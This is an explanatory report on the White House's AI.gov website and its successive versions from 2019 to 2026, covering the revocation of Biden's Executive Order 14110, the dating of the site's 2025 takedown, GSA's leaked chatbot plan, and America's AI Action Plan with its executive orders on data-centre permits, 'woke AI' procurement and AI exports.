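# AI.gov's 2025 overhaul and America's AI Action Plan

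## What AI.gov was before 2025

AI.gov is the White House's public website on artificial intelligence. The first Trump administration opened it in 2019, the Biden administration rebuilt it twice, and the second Trump administration took down the Biden version in 2025. The replacement opened on 23 July 2025 and presents "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan), a policy document the White House published the same day. The last Biden-era site had developed around a single executive order, so its future depended largely on whether later presidents kept that order.

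An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can set deadlines, require agencies to write guidance or change how they hire and buy, and direct them to use powers Congress has already given them. It cannot change a statute or spend money Congress has not provided, and it can impose duties on private companies only where existing law allows it. A later president can revoke an order without asking Congress, whereas a statute stands until Congress repeals it.

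### The versions of 2019 and 2021

On 11 February 2019, President Trump signed his first executive order on AI, which started the American AI Initiative, a programme covering research funding, federal computing and data, technical standards, the workforce and cooperation with allies. The website launched on 19 March. Jessie Bur reported in *Federal Times* that the site's four themes were innovation, industry, workers and American values.

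The National Archives keeps the site's text as it stood in January 2021. It mostly describes the White House's own work, including a 2018 summit on AI in industry, a 2019 summit on AI in government, and a commitment to double federal investment in AI research. Two days after the site launched, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained in *White House Launches AI Website, Questions About Public Input Remain* (2019) that the public still had no way to comment.

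Two measures from the end of that administration shaped what came later. In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in the federal government, which required agencies to catalogue how they used AI. The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021, according to HealthITAnalytics' *White House Announces Website to Advance Artificial Intelligence*. The Act gave federal coordination of AI research a basis in law, and the White House set up a National AI Initiative Office that same month to manage that coordination.

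The second version of AI.gov was that office's public website. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released it on 5 May 2021, and the White House announcement described it as a site for information on the "responsible use of trustworthy" AI. EPIC's *White House Launches Website for National AI Initiative, AI.gov* noted that "Advancing Trustworthy AI" and "International Cooperation" were now two of six listed priorities. There was some continuity with the Trump administration. Trump's December 2020 order also had "trustworthy" in its title, and the office's director, Lynne Parker, had been his White House's assistant director for AI.

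### Executive Order 14110

The third version went up on 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. VentureBeat's *White House unveils AI.gov in a historic move towards comprehensive AI oversight* called it a new website, although the address was old. The emphasis shifted to safety and security standards, civil rights guidance, effects on jobs, and a portal for recruiting AI specialists into government.

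The executive order behind it gave directives to more than twenty agencies, with deadlines between 30 and 365 days, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. Most of the duties fell on the government. The main duties outside it fell on developers of what the order called "dual-use foundation models", meaning very capable general-purpose models that could also be used for dangerous ends. These companies had to give the Department of Commerce information about their most powerful systems, especially safety test results, and report any computing cluster large enough to train one.

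An executive order could not have imposed that duty alone, so the administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Three months after the signing, the White House reported that agencies had used the act to compel the disclosures. A companion measure would have made US cloud companies alert the government when foreign customers trained the most powerful models, but it needed a formal rule, and the Department of Commerce had only proposed a draft by then. American developers had to report to the government, but the order did not require any company to get a licence before releasing a model.

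Much of the technical work went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards. The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary*, a chart of the order by the law firm Brownstein. The work included a generative AI supplement to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its existing guide to finding and handling AI risks, and an initiative on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities. NIST also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

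The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued rules for agencies' own use of AI on 28 March 2024. Agencies had until 1 December to put "concrete safeguards" in place, as Axios reported in *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024). The strictest requirements applied to uses that could affect people's rights or safety. By 16 December, according to *AI in Action*, a page on the federal site CIO.gov, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the uses that affected rights had a process for people to contest an outcome or choose a human alternative. OMB gave some agencies more time.

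The order also required each agency to name a chief AI officer and started a hiring drive, the National AI Talent Surge. After a year, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every task due so far on schedule, more than one hundred in all. That is the administration's own count, and a completed task did not always mean that a rule was in force. The list of achievements at three months, for example, had included the cloud rule, which was still a draft.

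### The site in January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. A copy of the site's National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) page from that month still has the Biden-era menu. The menu lists administration actions, government use of AI, inventories of federal AI uses, research and teaching, immigration, job applications, public input, a research programme called AI Aspirations, and NAIAC itself. Most of the surviving text from the other pages dates from 2024.

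*Administration Actions on AI* listed Executive Order 14110 first, followed by a national security memorandum on AI and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. It also included NIST's risk framework and the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from fifteen AI companies. The order and the OMB policy bound agencies, but the Blueprint was guidance and the companies' commitments were not legally enforceable.

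Two pages on AI.gov covered the government's own use of AI. *Government Use of AI* explained the OMB policy, including the public comment period on its draft, held in November and December 2023. The inventories page linked to agencies' lists of their AI systems, which ranged across health care, transport, the environment and benefits. *The Government is Using AI to Better Serve the Public* (2023) included the example of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration using AI to study urban heat.

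OMB explained in the *2024 Federal Agency Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* (2024) that the inventories were based on Trump's order of December 2020, the Advancing American AI Act, and the 2024 OMB policy. They did not depend on Biden's order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked the inventories of 20 agencies and found gaps or errors in 15. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

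Three other pages were meant to recruit people. *Research and Teach AI* directed academics to grants, fellowships and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which was to give researchers and students computing power, data and models they could not otherwise afford. The immigration page, *Bring your AI Skills to the U.S.*, matched types of applicant to visas, such as the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability, and linked to further information in Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Russian. The page originated in the order, which required the State Department to publish a guide for AI experts on AI.gov, according to a note on JD Supra.

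The hiring page, *Join the National AI Talent Surge*, advertised jobs putting AI to use in agencies, building the government's capacity to regulate it, and overseeing federal research. The openings included positions in the Pentagon's AI office and the Department of Homeland Security's new AI Corps. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) called the page a "single front door". In the month after the order, AI applications to the government's technology fellowships and similar programmes rose by an average of 288% over earlier periods.

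Hiring was slower. The Task Force counted about 172 hires in the first five months, more than 150 of them reported by agencies that had recruited directly. Agencies other than the Department of Defense planned to hire over 500 more people by September 2025 and said they needed another 350 beyond that. To speed up hiring, the government's personnel office let agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates for AI jobs, and agencies did so for about 30% of AI job announcements.

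By then, EPIC's 2019 complaint no longer held. *Make Your Voice Heard* listed open consultations, many of which resulted directly from the order. In spring 2024 they included OMB's questions about buying AI responsibly, the draft cloud rule, and four NIST drafts, among them one on the risks of generative AI and one on synthetic content. *AI Aspirations*, the most optimistic part of the site, set out seven public goals for AI research, such as finding medicines in months rather than decades, and presented managing risk as the foundation for reaching them.

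### NAIAC and the safety documents

NAIAC produced the longest treatments of AI safety on the site. Congress had provided for the committee in a defence act, and it first met in May 2022 to advise the president and the National AI Initiative Office. Its members came from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, and from universities, civil society and the trade union federation AFL-CIO. A separate subcommittee dealt with police use of AI. By June 2024, NAIAC had heard from more than 70 experts in 26 public sessions, according to a NIST presentation (2024).

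The committee could only advise, though some of its advice closely matched later policy. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) sets the committee's first-year proposals beside sections of Executive Order 14110. For instance, the committee had asked for chief AI officers, and section 10 of the order required them. These matches do not show that NAIAC caused the policies. The committee also claimed the research resource pilot as one of its priorities, but it had been backing a separate task force's plan, which the order credits.

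The January 2025 page listed 31 NAIAC documents. Most dealt with literacy, jobs, science, procurement and policing rather than the dangers of the most advanced models. In two of them, NAIAC asked the government to narrow the exceptions that let agencies leave systems out of the inventories.

The fullest is NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024), the committee's findings of May 2024. It argues that safety covers both discrimination by simple automated systems and the possible use of advanced models to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that testing a model alone will miss harms that arise from how people and institutions use it. The committee wanted the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had launched in November 2023, to work across that whole range, and it asked the government to pay for more research. It had some grounds for thinking the field unbalanced, since one survey it cited found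 that 86% of evaluations of generative AI looked at what the system could do, and not at how people interacted with it or how it affected society. The committee described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative", a judgement about the research of early 2024 that it based largely on what two of its invited experts had said.

NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (December 2023) addresses the institute's funding and independence. The institute was assembling a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups. The committee warned against leaving sensitive work to volunteers and wanted the institute to have its own full-time researchers and computing power. It did not propose an amount but cited Britain's initial £100 million for a similar body.

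The shortest is NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), a two-sentence statement from October. The committee wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits. It took no position on how likely an existential disaster was. It published the statement alongside *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), which lists dangers ranging from biased decisions and lost jobs to threats to global security.

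Because an act of Congress established NAIAC, the revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not abolish it. Two days later, the committee had a draft of its advice for the new president. NAIAC's *New Administration Report Draft* (2025) set out ten issues, beginning with the workforce, AI literacy and education, as ways to keep the United States ahead in AI. It presented safety and standards as a means to wider adoption.

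## How the Biden-era site came down and where its documents went

### The two orders of January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 in an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". That order cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In the text published in the Federal Register (2025), the AI order is listed between one on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions relating to the West Bank. The opening section attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI, so the revocation came without any reason specific to the technology.

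The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Executive Order 14110, and GAO also identifies the revoking order as 14148. People often credit the revocation by mistake to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later, probably because of that order's wording. Its first section states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but no later section names anything to revoke. Section 5, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

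Executive Order 14179 set a new goal for federal policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It gave Trump's science adviser, national security adviser and special adviser for AI and crypto 180 days, until 22 July, to write a plan for reaching that goal. The White House published the Action Plan a day after the deadline.

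Section 5 of the order required the same three officials to immediately review what agencies had already done on Biden's instructions and identify any actions that might get in the way of the new goal. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The review mattered because revoking an order does not cancel the guidance that agencies have issued under it. The order of 20 January had also called for a review, but assigned it to the heads of the White House's domestic and economic policy councils, who had to cover every subject on the list.

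The day after Trump signed the second order, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* said that agencies had "essentially completed" their tasks under Biden's order, so repealing it had little practical effect. That is accurate for one-off tasks, such as writing guidelines and appointing chief AI officers, but less accurate for continuing duties. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted key safety and transparency requirements for AI developers. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Biden administration never finished its draft cloud rule or its proposed rule on developers' reporting. Trump's freeze on new regulations then put the cloud rule on hold.

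Executive Order 14179 also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10, the March 2024 memo on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, the memo on how they buy it. OMB released the replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, on 3 April, according to Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*. The release came ten days after the deadline, and until then the Biden-era policy on using AI stayed in place, even though the order behind it had been revoked.

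The new memos changed the requirements less than the White House's language suggests, a point that Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* makes in its title. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the memos as a fundamental change of direction, and in the White House's announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. Under M-25-21, agencies must test "high-impact AI" before using it and assess its effects, as the consultancy ML Strategies explains. This category covers systems whose output is the basis for decisions about such things as civil rights, housing, credit, jobs and health.

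### Dating the takedown

The White House does not seem to have announced that it was taking down AI.gov or explained why, so the date has to be worked out from evidence that other people left.

The ACLU of Massachusetts, the state branch of a civil liberties organisation, began saving federal AI documents before the inauguration. The day after the election, Trump had promised to repeal Biden's Executive Order 14110, and the group saw "no guarantee" that records of Biden-era policy would stay available. Its collection holds more than 250 documents and web pages from across the government, including the text of the order, both OMB memos, and many agencies' AI inventories and compliance plans.

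Thirty of the entries come from NAIAC, and one is a copy of the committee's page on AI.gov. The copy shows that the Biden-era site was still running in January 2025, but not when it came down. The collection does not list some of the site's pages, including those on hiring and immigration, and the group refers readers to the Internet Archive for anything missing.

A second set of copies narrows the date. NIST, which provides management support to NAIAC, listed the committee's published work "as of 1/21/2025" in *NAIAC* (2025). Of the 33 entries, 32 link to the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of dated web captures. All 32 links carry the same time stamp, which corresponds to 2:36 p.m. in Washington on 21 January.

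The stamps are probably identical because whoever made the list copied the links from a single Wayback Machine capture of the NAIAC page. Links on a captured page take on the time of that capture. If so, the page was still up the day after the revocation. The stamps do not prove this, because the Wayback Machine serves the nearest capture it has when it holds none for the exact time in a link. For the same reason, the individual files may have been captured on other days.

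NIST's list includes two session records dated October 2024 that do not appear on the page the ACLU of Massachusetts saved. One, on AI and "just transitions" for American workers, is the only entry without a link. NIST says it is unavailable online and asks readers to request a copy by email. Readers must also request agendas and minutes by email, although the old AI.gov page linked directly to many of them.

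The next evidence comes from coverage of NAIAC's meeting on its advice for the new president, which MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump* dates to 28 January. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) noted that NIST's page about the committee still existed, but that links lower down, including one to the members' biographies, "now point to WhiteHouse.gov". FedScoop did not name AI.gov, but those links very likely used to lead there, because AI.gov had hosted the committee's member list. If so, and if the NIST captures are what they seem, the redirect began between 21 January and about 28 January.

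The redirect from AI.gov to whitehouse.gov lasted until the summer. 404 Media's *GitHub is Leaking Trump's Plans to 'Accelerate' AI Across Government* found that it was still in place in June. AI.gov had no site of its own for about six months before the new one opened. A redirect keeps the public from reaching the old pages, but it does not show whether anyone has deleted their files.

Search results can also mislead readers about what is still on ai.gov. A search index may return an old ai.gov address for NAIAC's report on its second year, along with the report's text. That text can come from an old stored copy, so it does not show that the file is still on the live site. A dated capture is safer for older material. The End of Term Web Archive, which collects federal websites around changes of administration, has a 2024 collection that readers can search through the Wayback Machine.

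Other federal pages about Biden's AI policy changed too. Capacity Media reported in *Trump revokes Biden AI rules in favour of 'free speech' development* that the White House page for Biden's order showed an error message after the handover. NIST's page, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, now has only one sentence, which says when the order was issued and rescinded.

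NAIAC still formally exists. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, updated in July 2026, links to the archived reports and invites nominations for members, but lists no scheduled meetings. NIST gives the names of current members only on request. Turnover may partly explain the inactivity. The terms of 23 of the 27 sitting members were due to end in April 2025, according to NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), a page that the ACLU of Massachusetts saved.

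### Routine turnover or deliberate removal

New presidents normally take over their predecessors' web addresses. The Biden Library's *Archived Websites* traces the practice of handing over WhiteHouse.gov back to the Clinton administration, and the National Archives keeps a "frozen" public copy of each outgoing White House site. AI.gov had already changed hands this way once, in 2021.

The new administration had different goals and also had to change the site in 2025 for practical reasons. Its pages stated what the Biden-Harris administration was "dedicated to", and its menu advertised Biden's AI hiring drive.

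The handling of the old content was less typical. The National Archives' *Archived Presidential White House Websites* lists the first Trump administration's AI site separately, under the title "Artificial Intelligence for the American People", but for Biden it lists only the main White House site. The government may well have kept AI.gov's files, since the National Archives stores official records in a separate electronic system, but the list has no frozen copy of the site that the public can browse. NIST eventually sent readers to a non-profit organisation for copies of a federal committee's reports.

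The argument for deliberate removal rests mostly on what happened to other sites. FedScoop reported that by February 2025 the administration had edited or taken down Biden-era websites including USAID.gov and reproductiverights.gov. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, said in Axios' *Inside the Internet Archive's race to save federal webpages* (2026) that entire government websites had never before gone offline in large numbers. The normal loss of web pages is too gradual to take down whole sites within weeks of an inauguration. Pew Research found that 38% of the pages available in 2013 had gone ten years later, according to ABC 17 News.

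The closest comparison on AI is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Raw Story's *Trump admin raises 'serious concerns' with latest mass scrubbing of gov sites*, citing *Wired*, reported that the FTC removed a post written under its previous chair, Lina Khan, that urged companies to consider the risks their AI systems posed to consumers "in the here and now". The page now shows an error. *Wired* had reported earlier removals in March 2025. The ACLU of Massachusetts' collection includes an FTC item titled "AI and the risk of consumer harm", which appears to be the same post.

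The FTC case is stronger evidence of deliberate removal than the AI.gov case. The FTC kept its website up but took down particular posts, so someone had to choose them. The White House replaced all of AI.gov, which removed pages about visas and research grants as well as those about safety.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a page that the same administration had put up, so a change of president cannot explain the removal. The page had announced on 5 May that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new AI models for security testing before releasing them. It was gone within about a week. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story carried by ARY News, reported that the link first produced an error and later led to the website of CAISI, the office responsible for the tests. The reason was not immediately clear, according to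 *Commerce Department quietly removes Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details*. The redirect reveals little about motive, since the department may have been tidying its pages or may have wanted the details out of sight.

On balance, the takedown of AI.gov looks like ordinary turnover, done with little care for the old documents. NIST was still linking to NAIAC's work on safety eighteen months later, which would be odd if the aim had been to hide it. But turnover does not explain why the government left the reports of a committee that Congress had created to an outside archive when it could have moved them to NIST's own website.

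### GSA's plan for the address

While AI.gov was redirecting to the White House, staff at GSA's Technology Transformation Services, run by former Tesla engineer Thomas Shedd, were preparing a different use for it. In June 2025, 404 Media found an early version of the site and some of its code on GitHub, a public platform for sharing software. The launch was planned for 4 July.

This AI.gov was meant for federal employees and had three parts. The first was a chatbot, though the draft did not describe its purpose. The second was an application programming interface (API), a shared connection that would let agencies' own software use commercial AI models. The draft listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as suppliers, and the code showed work on connections to Amazon's Bedrock service and Meta's Llama models. The third part was a console for tracking how much particular teams were using AI.

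The plan matched what Shedd had told staff in a February meeting, a recording of which 404 Media obtained. Shedd wanted AI agents to write software across the government and AI to analyse its contracts. Employees told 404 Media that the internal reaction was "pretty unanimously negative". They worried, among other things, that AI would introduce security flaws into government code or recommend cancelling contracts that agencies depended on. GSA did not immediately respond to the outlet's questions about the website.

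The exposed website was offline by 18 June. The leaked material described software for government offices, while the site that opened on 23 July presented a policy document. *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President's Plan* (2025), a note from the law firm Mintz, treated the leak as an early look at parts of the Action Plan. That reading was understandable, since the leaked site and the plan were both due in July at the same address.

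The day before that opening, a group of senators wrote to GSA and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, about the project. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office published (2025), they said there were "few official details" about the website. They asked whether it would replace federal employees or existing services, and whether GSA would report its uses in the inventories that M-25-21 requires. They also asked how GSA would test the system for errors and bias, and whether AI would write any of its code.

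The senators asked how GSA would choose suppliers and whether it would pay for actual usage or for a fixed number of users. They were concerned that a free trial could leave the agency dependent on one company's product. They were also worried about privacy, because DOGE already faced scrutiny over its handling of personal data and its reported work on a single central database. They asked for answers by 28 July.

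The leaked design never appeared at AI.gov. In August 2025, GSA opened a service for federal agencies at a separate address, USAi.gov, offering a chatbot and models from several companies. The service closely resembles the leaked project and was probably its successor.

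## The new site, the Action Plan and its executive orders

### What the White House put on AI.gov

The White House reopened AI.gov on 23 July 2025, a few hours before President Trump signed three executive orders on AI. TheWrap's *Trump White House Launches AI Website, Shares Plan for ‘Global Dominance’* (2025) described a site built around the Action Plan, with a section on a student competition that had no registration details yet. Trump signed the orders at a Washington summit hosted by the All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025).

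The home page, the White House's *AI Action Plan*, has a short statement of the Plan's aims followed by lists of executive orders, fact sheets, officials' remarks and articles. An early version of the executive order list has nine entries. Besides the three orders signed on launch day, it includes the April 2025 orders on AI education and federal procurement, Executive Order 14179, and the January 2025 order that revoked Executive Order 14110. The other two date from Trump's first term: the 2019 order that started the American AI Initiative and the December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government. The list omits all of Biden's orders, including 14110.

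By October 2026 the list had grown to thirteen orders, and the page also had twelve fact sheets. The remarks include testimony by OSTP director Michael Kratsios at a September 2025 Senate hearing called "AI've Got a Plan". In July 2026 the White House website's menu listed AI.gov among its "Key Initiatives", along with crypto and FIFA. The government launched America.gov in September 2026, but AI.gov was still a separate site the following month.

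The site's page on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has a brief introduction and the headings under each of the Plan's three "pillars". It omits the recommendations, which are in the full document. One heading about permits includes data centres in the full document, but the page leaves them out, presumably by mistake.

The site's education page and its page for the Presidential AI Challenge reflect an April 2025 order on teaching young people about AI. The White House's *Presidential AI Challenge Guidebook for Participation* (2025) states that the order created the competition to interest young Americans in AI and prepare them to use it at work. By late August 2025, more than 100 organisations had joined partnerships to provide AI teaching resources for schools. The guidebook directs other organisations that want to join to a whitehouse.gov address, so the programme does not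 operate only through AI.gov.

First Lady Melania Trump opened a meeting of the White House's AI education task force on 4 September, according to Government Executive's *Agencies and industry announce efforts to further Presidential AI Challenge* (2025). In June 2026 she hosted the award ceremony for the challenge's first national champions. The students' projects included tools to help with homework, bullying and visual impairment, according to Langreo and Prothero's *White House Honors AI Challenge Winners as Tech Backlash Grows* (2026).

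### How the White House wrote the Plan

OSTP asked for public comments on 6 February 2025, two weeks after Executive Order 14179 called for a plan, and closed the request on 15 March. Accounts differ on how many it received because they rely on counts from different dates. Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025) reported 8,755 on 21 March, before the government had published any of them. In April the White House (2025) announced the publication of more than 10,000. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, gives the exact number as 10,068 in *Comments Received in Response to*, excluding duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

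Some commenters released their submissions early, and Mintz found that several large technology companies had made similar requests. They wanted the right to train models on copyrighted material, looser controls on chip exports, and a single federal approach in place of differing state laws. One AI company offered the government voluntary access and information in return for relief from the 781 state AI bills it counted that year. Hollywood actors, writers and directors opposed the copyright request, and an organisation of state legislators defended the states' work as a model for federal policy. The finished Plan took up the complaint about state laws in softer terms than the companies had used, and made no recommendation on copyright.

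According to Wikipedia's article *AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, then an OSTP adviser, was the plan's main staff drafter. Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the introduction. Sacks was the special adviser for AI and crypto, and Rubio was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

### What the Plan recommends

Sources usually describe the Plan as 28 pages long. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives 23, probably because it counts only the numbered pages of text, not the cover and contents.

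The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It lists "recommended policy actions" under 30 headings and names a lead agency for many of them. Construction Dive reported that the White House put the total at more than 90 and said the administration would carry them out "in the coming weeks and months". Curl, who sorted the actions by agency, counted about 125 to 150, depending on how one counts work shared by several agencies.

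None of these actions is binding by itself. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler calls the Plan "not self-executing", meaning nothing happens until an agency acts on it. Most recommendations have no deadline, and many are only for an agency to "explore" or "consider" something. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the three orders signed the same day do bind federal agencies.

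More than half of the recommendations are in the first pillar, on innovation. One calls for a review of every FTC investigation that began under the previous administration, to check that none relies on a theory of liability that "unduly" burdens AI innovation. The review would also cover final orders, settlements and court injunctions, and the government would try to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. The Plan does not define an undue burden, which leaves the reviewers a lot of discretion.

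Another recommendation in the same pillar is for GSA to set up a "procurement toolbox" through which any agency could choose among several AI models. This toolbox closely resembles GSA's abandoned plan for the AI.gov address. The Plan also recommends that the Department of Labor create a research hub to study AI's effects on jobs, and that it use existing funds, where appropriate, to retrain people who lose work because of AI.

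The infrastructure pillar is mostly about building data centres and finding enough electricity for them. It recommends opening federal land to data centres and the power plants that supply them, and keeping existing plants from closing too early. It also proposes national skill standards and apprenticeships for electricians and other tradespeople, because the construction would need more of them.

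The Plan's third pillar recommends government support for exporting complete packages of American AI technology. But it also asks the Department of Commerce to explore using location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern", and to write new export controls on components of chip-making machines. Existing controls covered the main machines but left out many of their parts.

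### The order on data centre permits

Executive Order 14318 applies to AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to what they depend on, such as transmission lines, gas turbines and chip factories. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), makes a project eligible for help if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or if it protects national security. The secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy can each designate other projects, so the thresholds do not exclude much.

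The order has two provisions meant to shorten environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act normally requires agencies to study the effects of major federal actions, but they can exempt categories of action that rarely do significant harm. Agencies had 10 days to identify existing exemptions that could help data centres, and the White House's environmental council was to coordinate new ones. The order also presumes that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost does not give the government real control over it, so such funding would not normally trigger a review.

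Two other tasks were due within 180 days, by January 2026. The Environmental Protection Agency had to write guidance to speed up the reuse of polluted land, and the Army had to decide whether data centre projects needed their own nationwide permit for work affecting rivers and wetlands. The order also required the Department of Commerce to start offering financial support, and the departments of the interior and energy to make sites available, but set no deadline for either task. The day after the order, the Department of Energy named four of its sites for AI data centres.

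Biden had already tried to put AI data centres on federal land through Executive Order 14141, which he signed six days before leaving office. The order remained in force after the revocations of January 2025. Trump's permitting order revoked it, the last of Biden's major AI orders, on the day the new site opened.

### The order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), applies to the large language models that agencies buy. It states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A model that an agency buys must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when someone asks for facts, and it must be neutral, without favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may still build in a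 political judgement if the user asks for it or can readily see it.

OMB had 120 days to issue guidance on how agencies should apply this, and did so on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to put the two conditions into all new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report outputs that broke the conditions. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

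In practice, vendors mainly have to hand over documents. At a minimum, an agency must ask for the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of how it works and what risks its developer found, help materials for users, and a channel for complaints. For some uses, an agency may want more, such as the standing instructions the developer gives the model or the results of tests for political bias. It can also ask about changes made to comply with regulations from any government except the federal one, which would include state regulations.

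The guidance is milder than the order's title suggests. OMB repeats the neutrality condition but drops the words "such as DEI". Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance does not stop agencies from buying any particular model. It also exempts national security systems and does not require the contract terms for models that agencies get under free, open-source licences. But under the order, a vendor that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay the cost of removing its model.

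Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is hard to answer because an agency that asks only for the minimum documents learns only what the developer has chosen to report. The rules are nevertheless reaching contracts. In May 2026, two months after OMB's deadline, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) set out how the department would apply them.

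### The order on AI exports

Executive Order 14320 gave the Department of Commerce 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to create the American AI Exports Program. The department had to invite consortia of companies to propose "full-stack" packages. Each package had to include hardware, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for particular uses (Federal Register, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). Each consortium had to name its target countries, explain who would build and own the data centres, and say what federal help it wanted. Existing export controls still applied.

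Consortia that the department selects get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, investment and political risk insurance. A group chaired by the secretary of state coordinates that support. The order relies on what existing agencies can already offer and creates no new fund.

The department asked for input in October 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*, but more than a year passed before it selected any consortia. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (June 2026), Winter-Levy and Tawil argued that the administration should run the programme as economic statecraft. They worried that it would approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

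In November 2026 the department chose 33 consortia. Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake are among the 19 companies leading them, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026), so some companies must lead more than one. A selected consortium does not necessarily have a buyer. Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reported that applications for help with specific export deals were due to open on 30 November, sixteen months after Trump signed the order. It is too early to judge whether the programme is producing new sales, and including companies that already sell worldwide does not settle Winter-Levy and Tawil's concern.

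Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the programme had by then been renamed American SI Exports, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence". The department's planned gateway for exporters has also changed "AI" to "SI" in its name, though the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) still uses a banner image labelled "National AI Center".

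### From recommendation to order: state AI laws

The Plan's recommendations on state AI laws were among its softer passages, but they became government policy. Earlier in July 2025, the Senate had removed a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Plan recommended ways to discourage such regulation without a new statute, and IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* treated this as another attempt to restrain the states.

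The Plan worded its position on state AI laws cautiously. It opposed sending AI-related federal money to states with "burdensome" AI rules, but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not restrict innovation too much. It recommended that OMB work with agencies to "consider" a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary grants, and limit funding if those rules might make the money less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to evaluate whether state AI rules interfered with its work.

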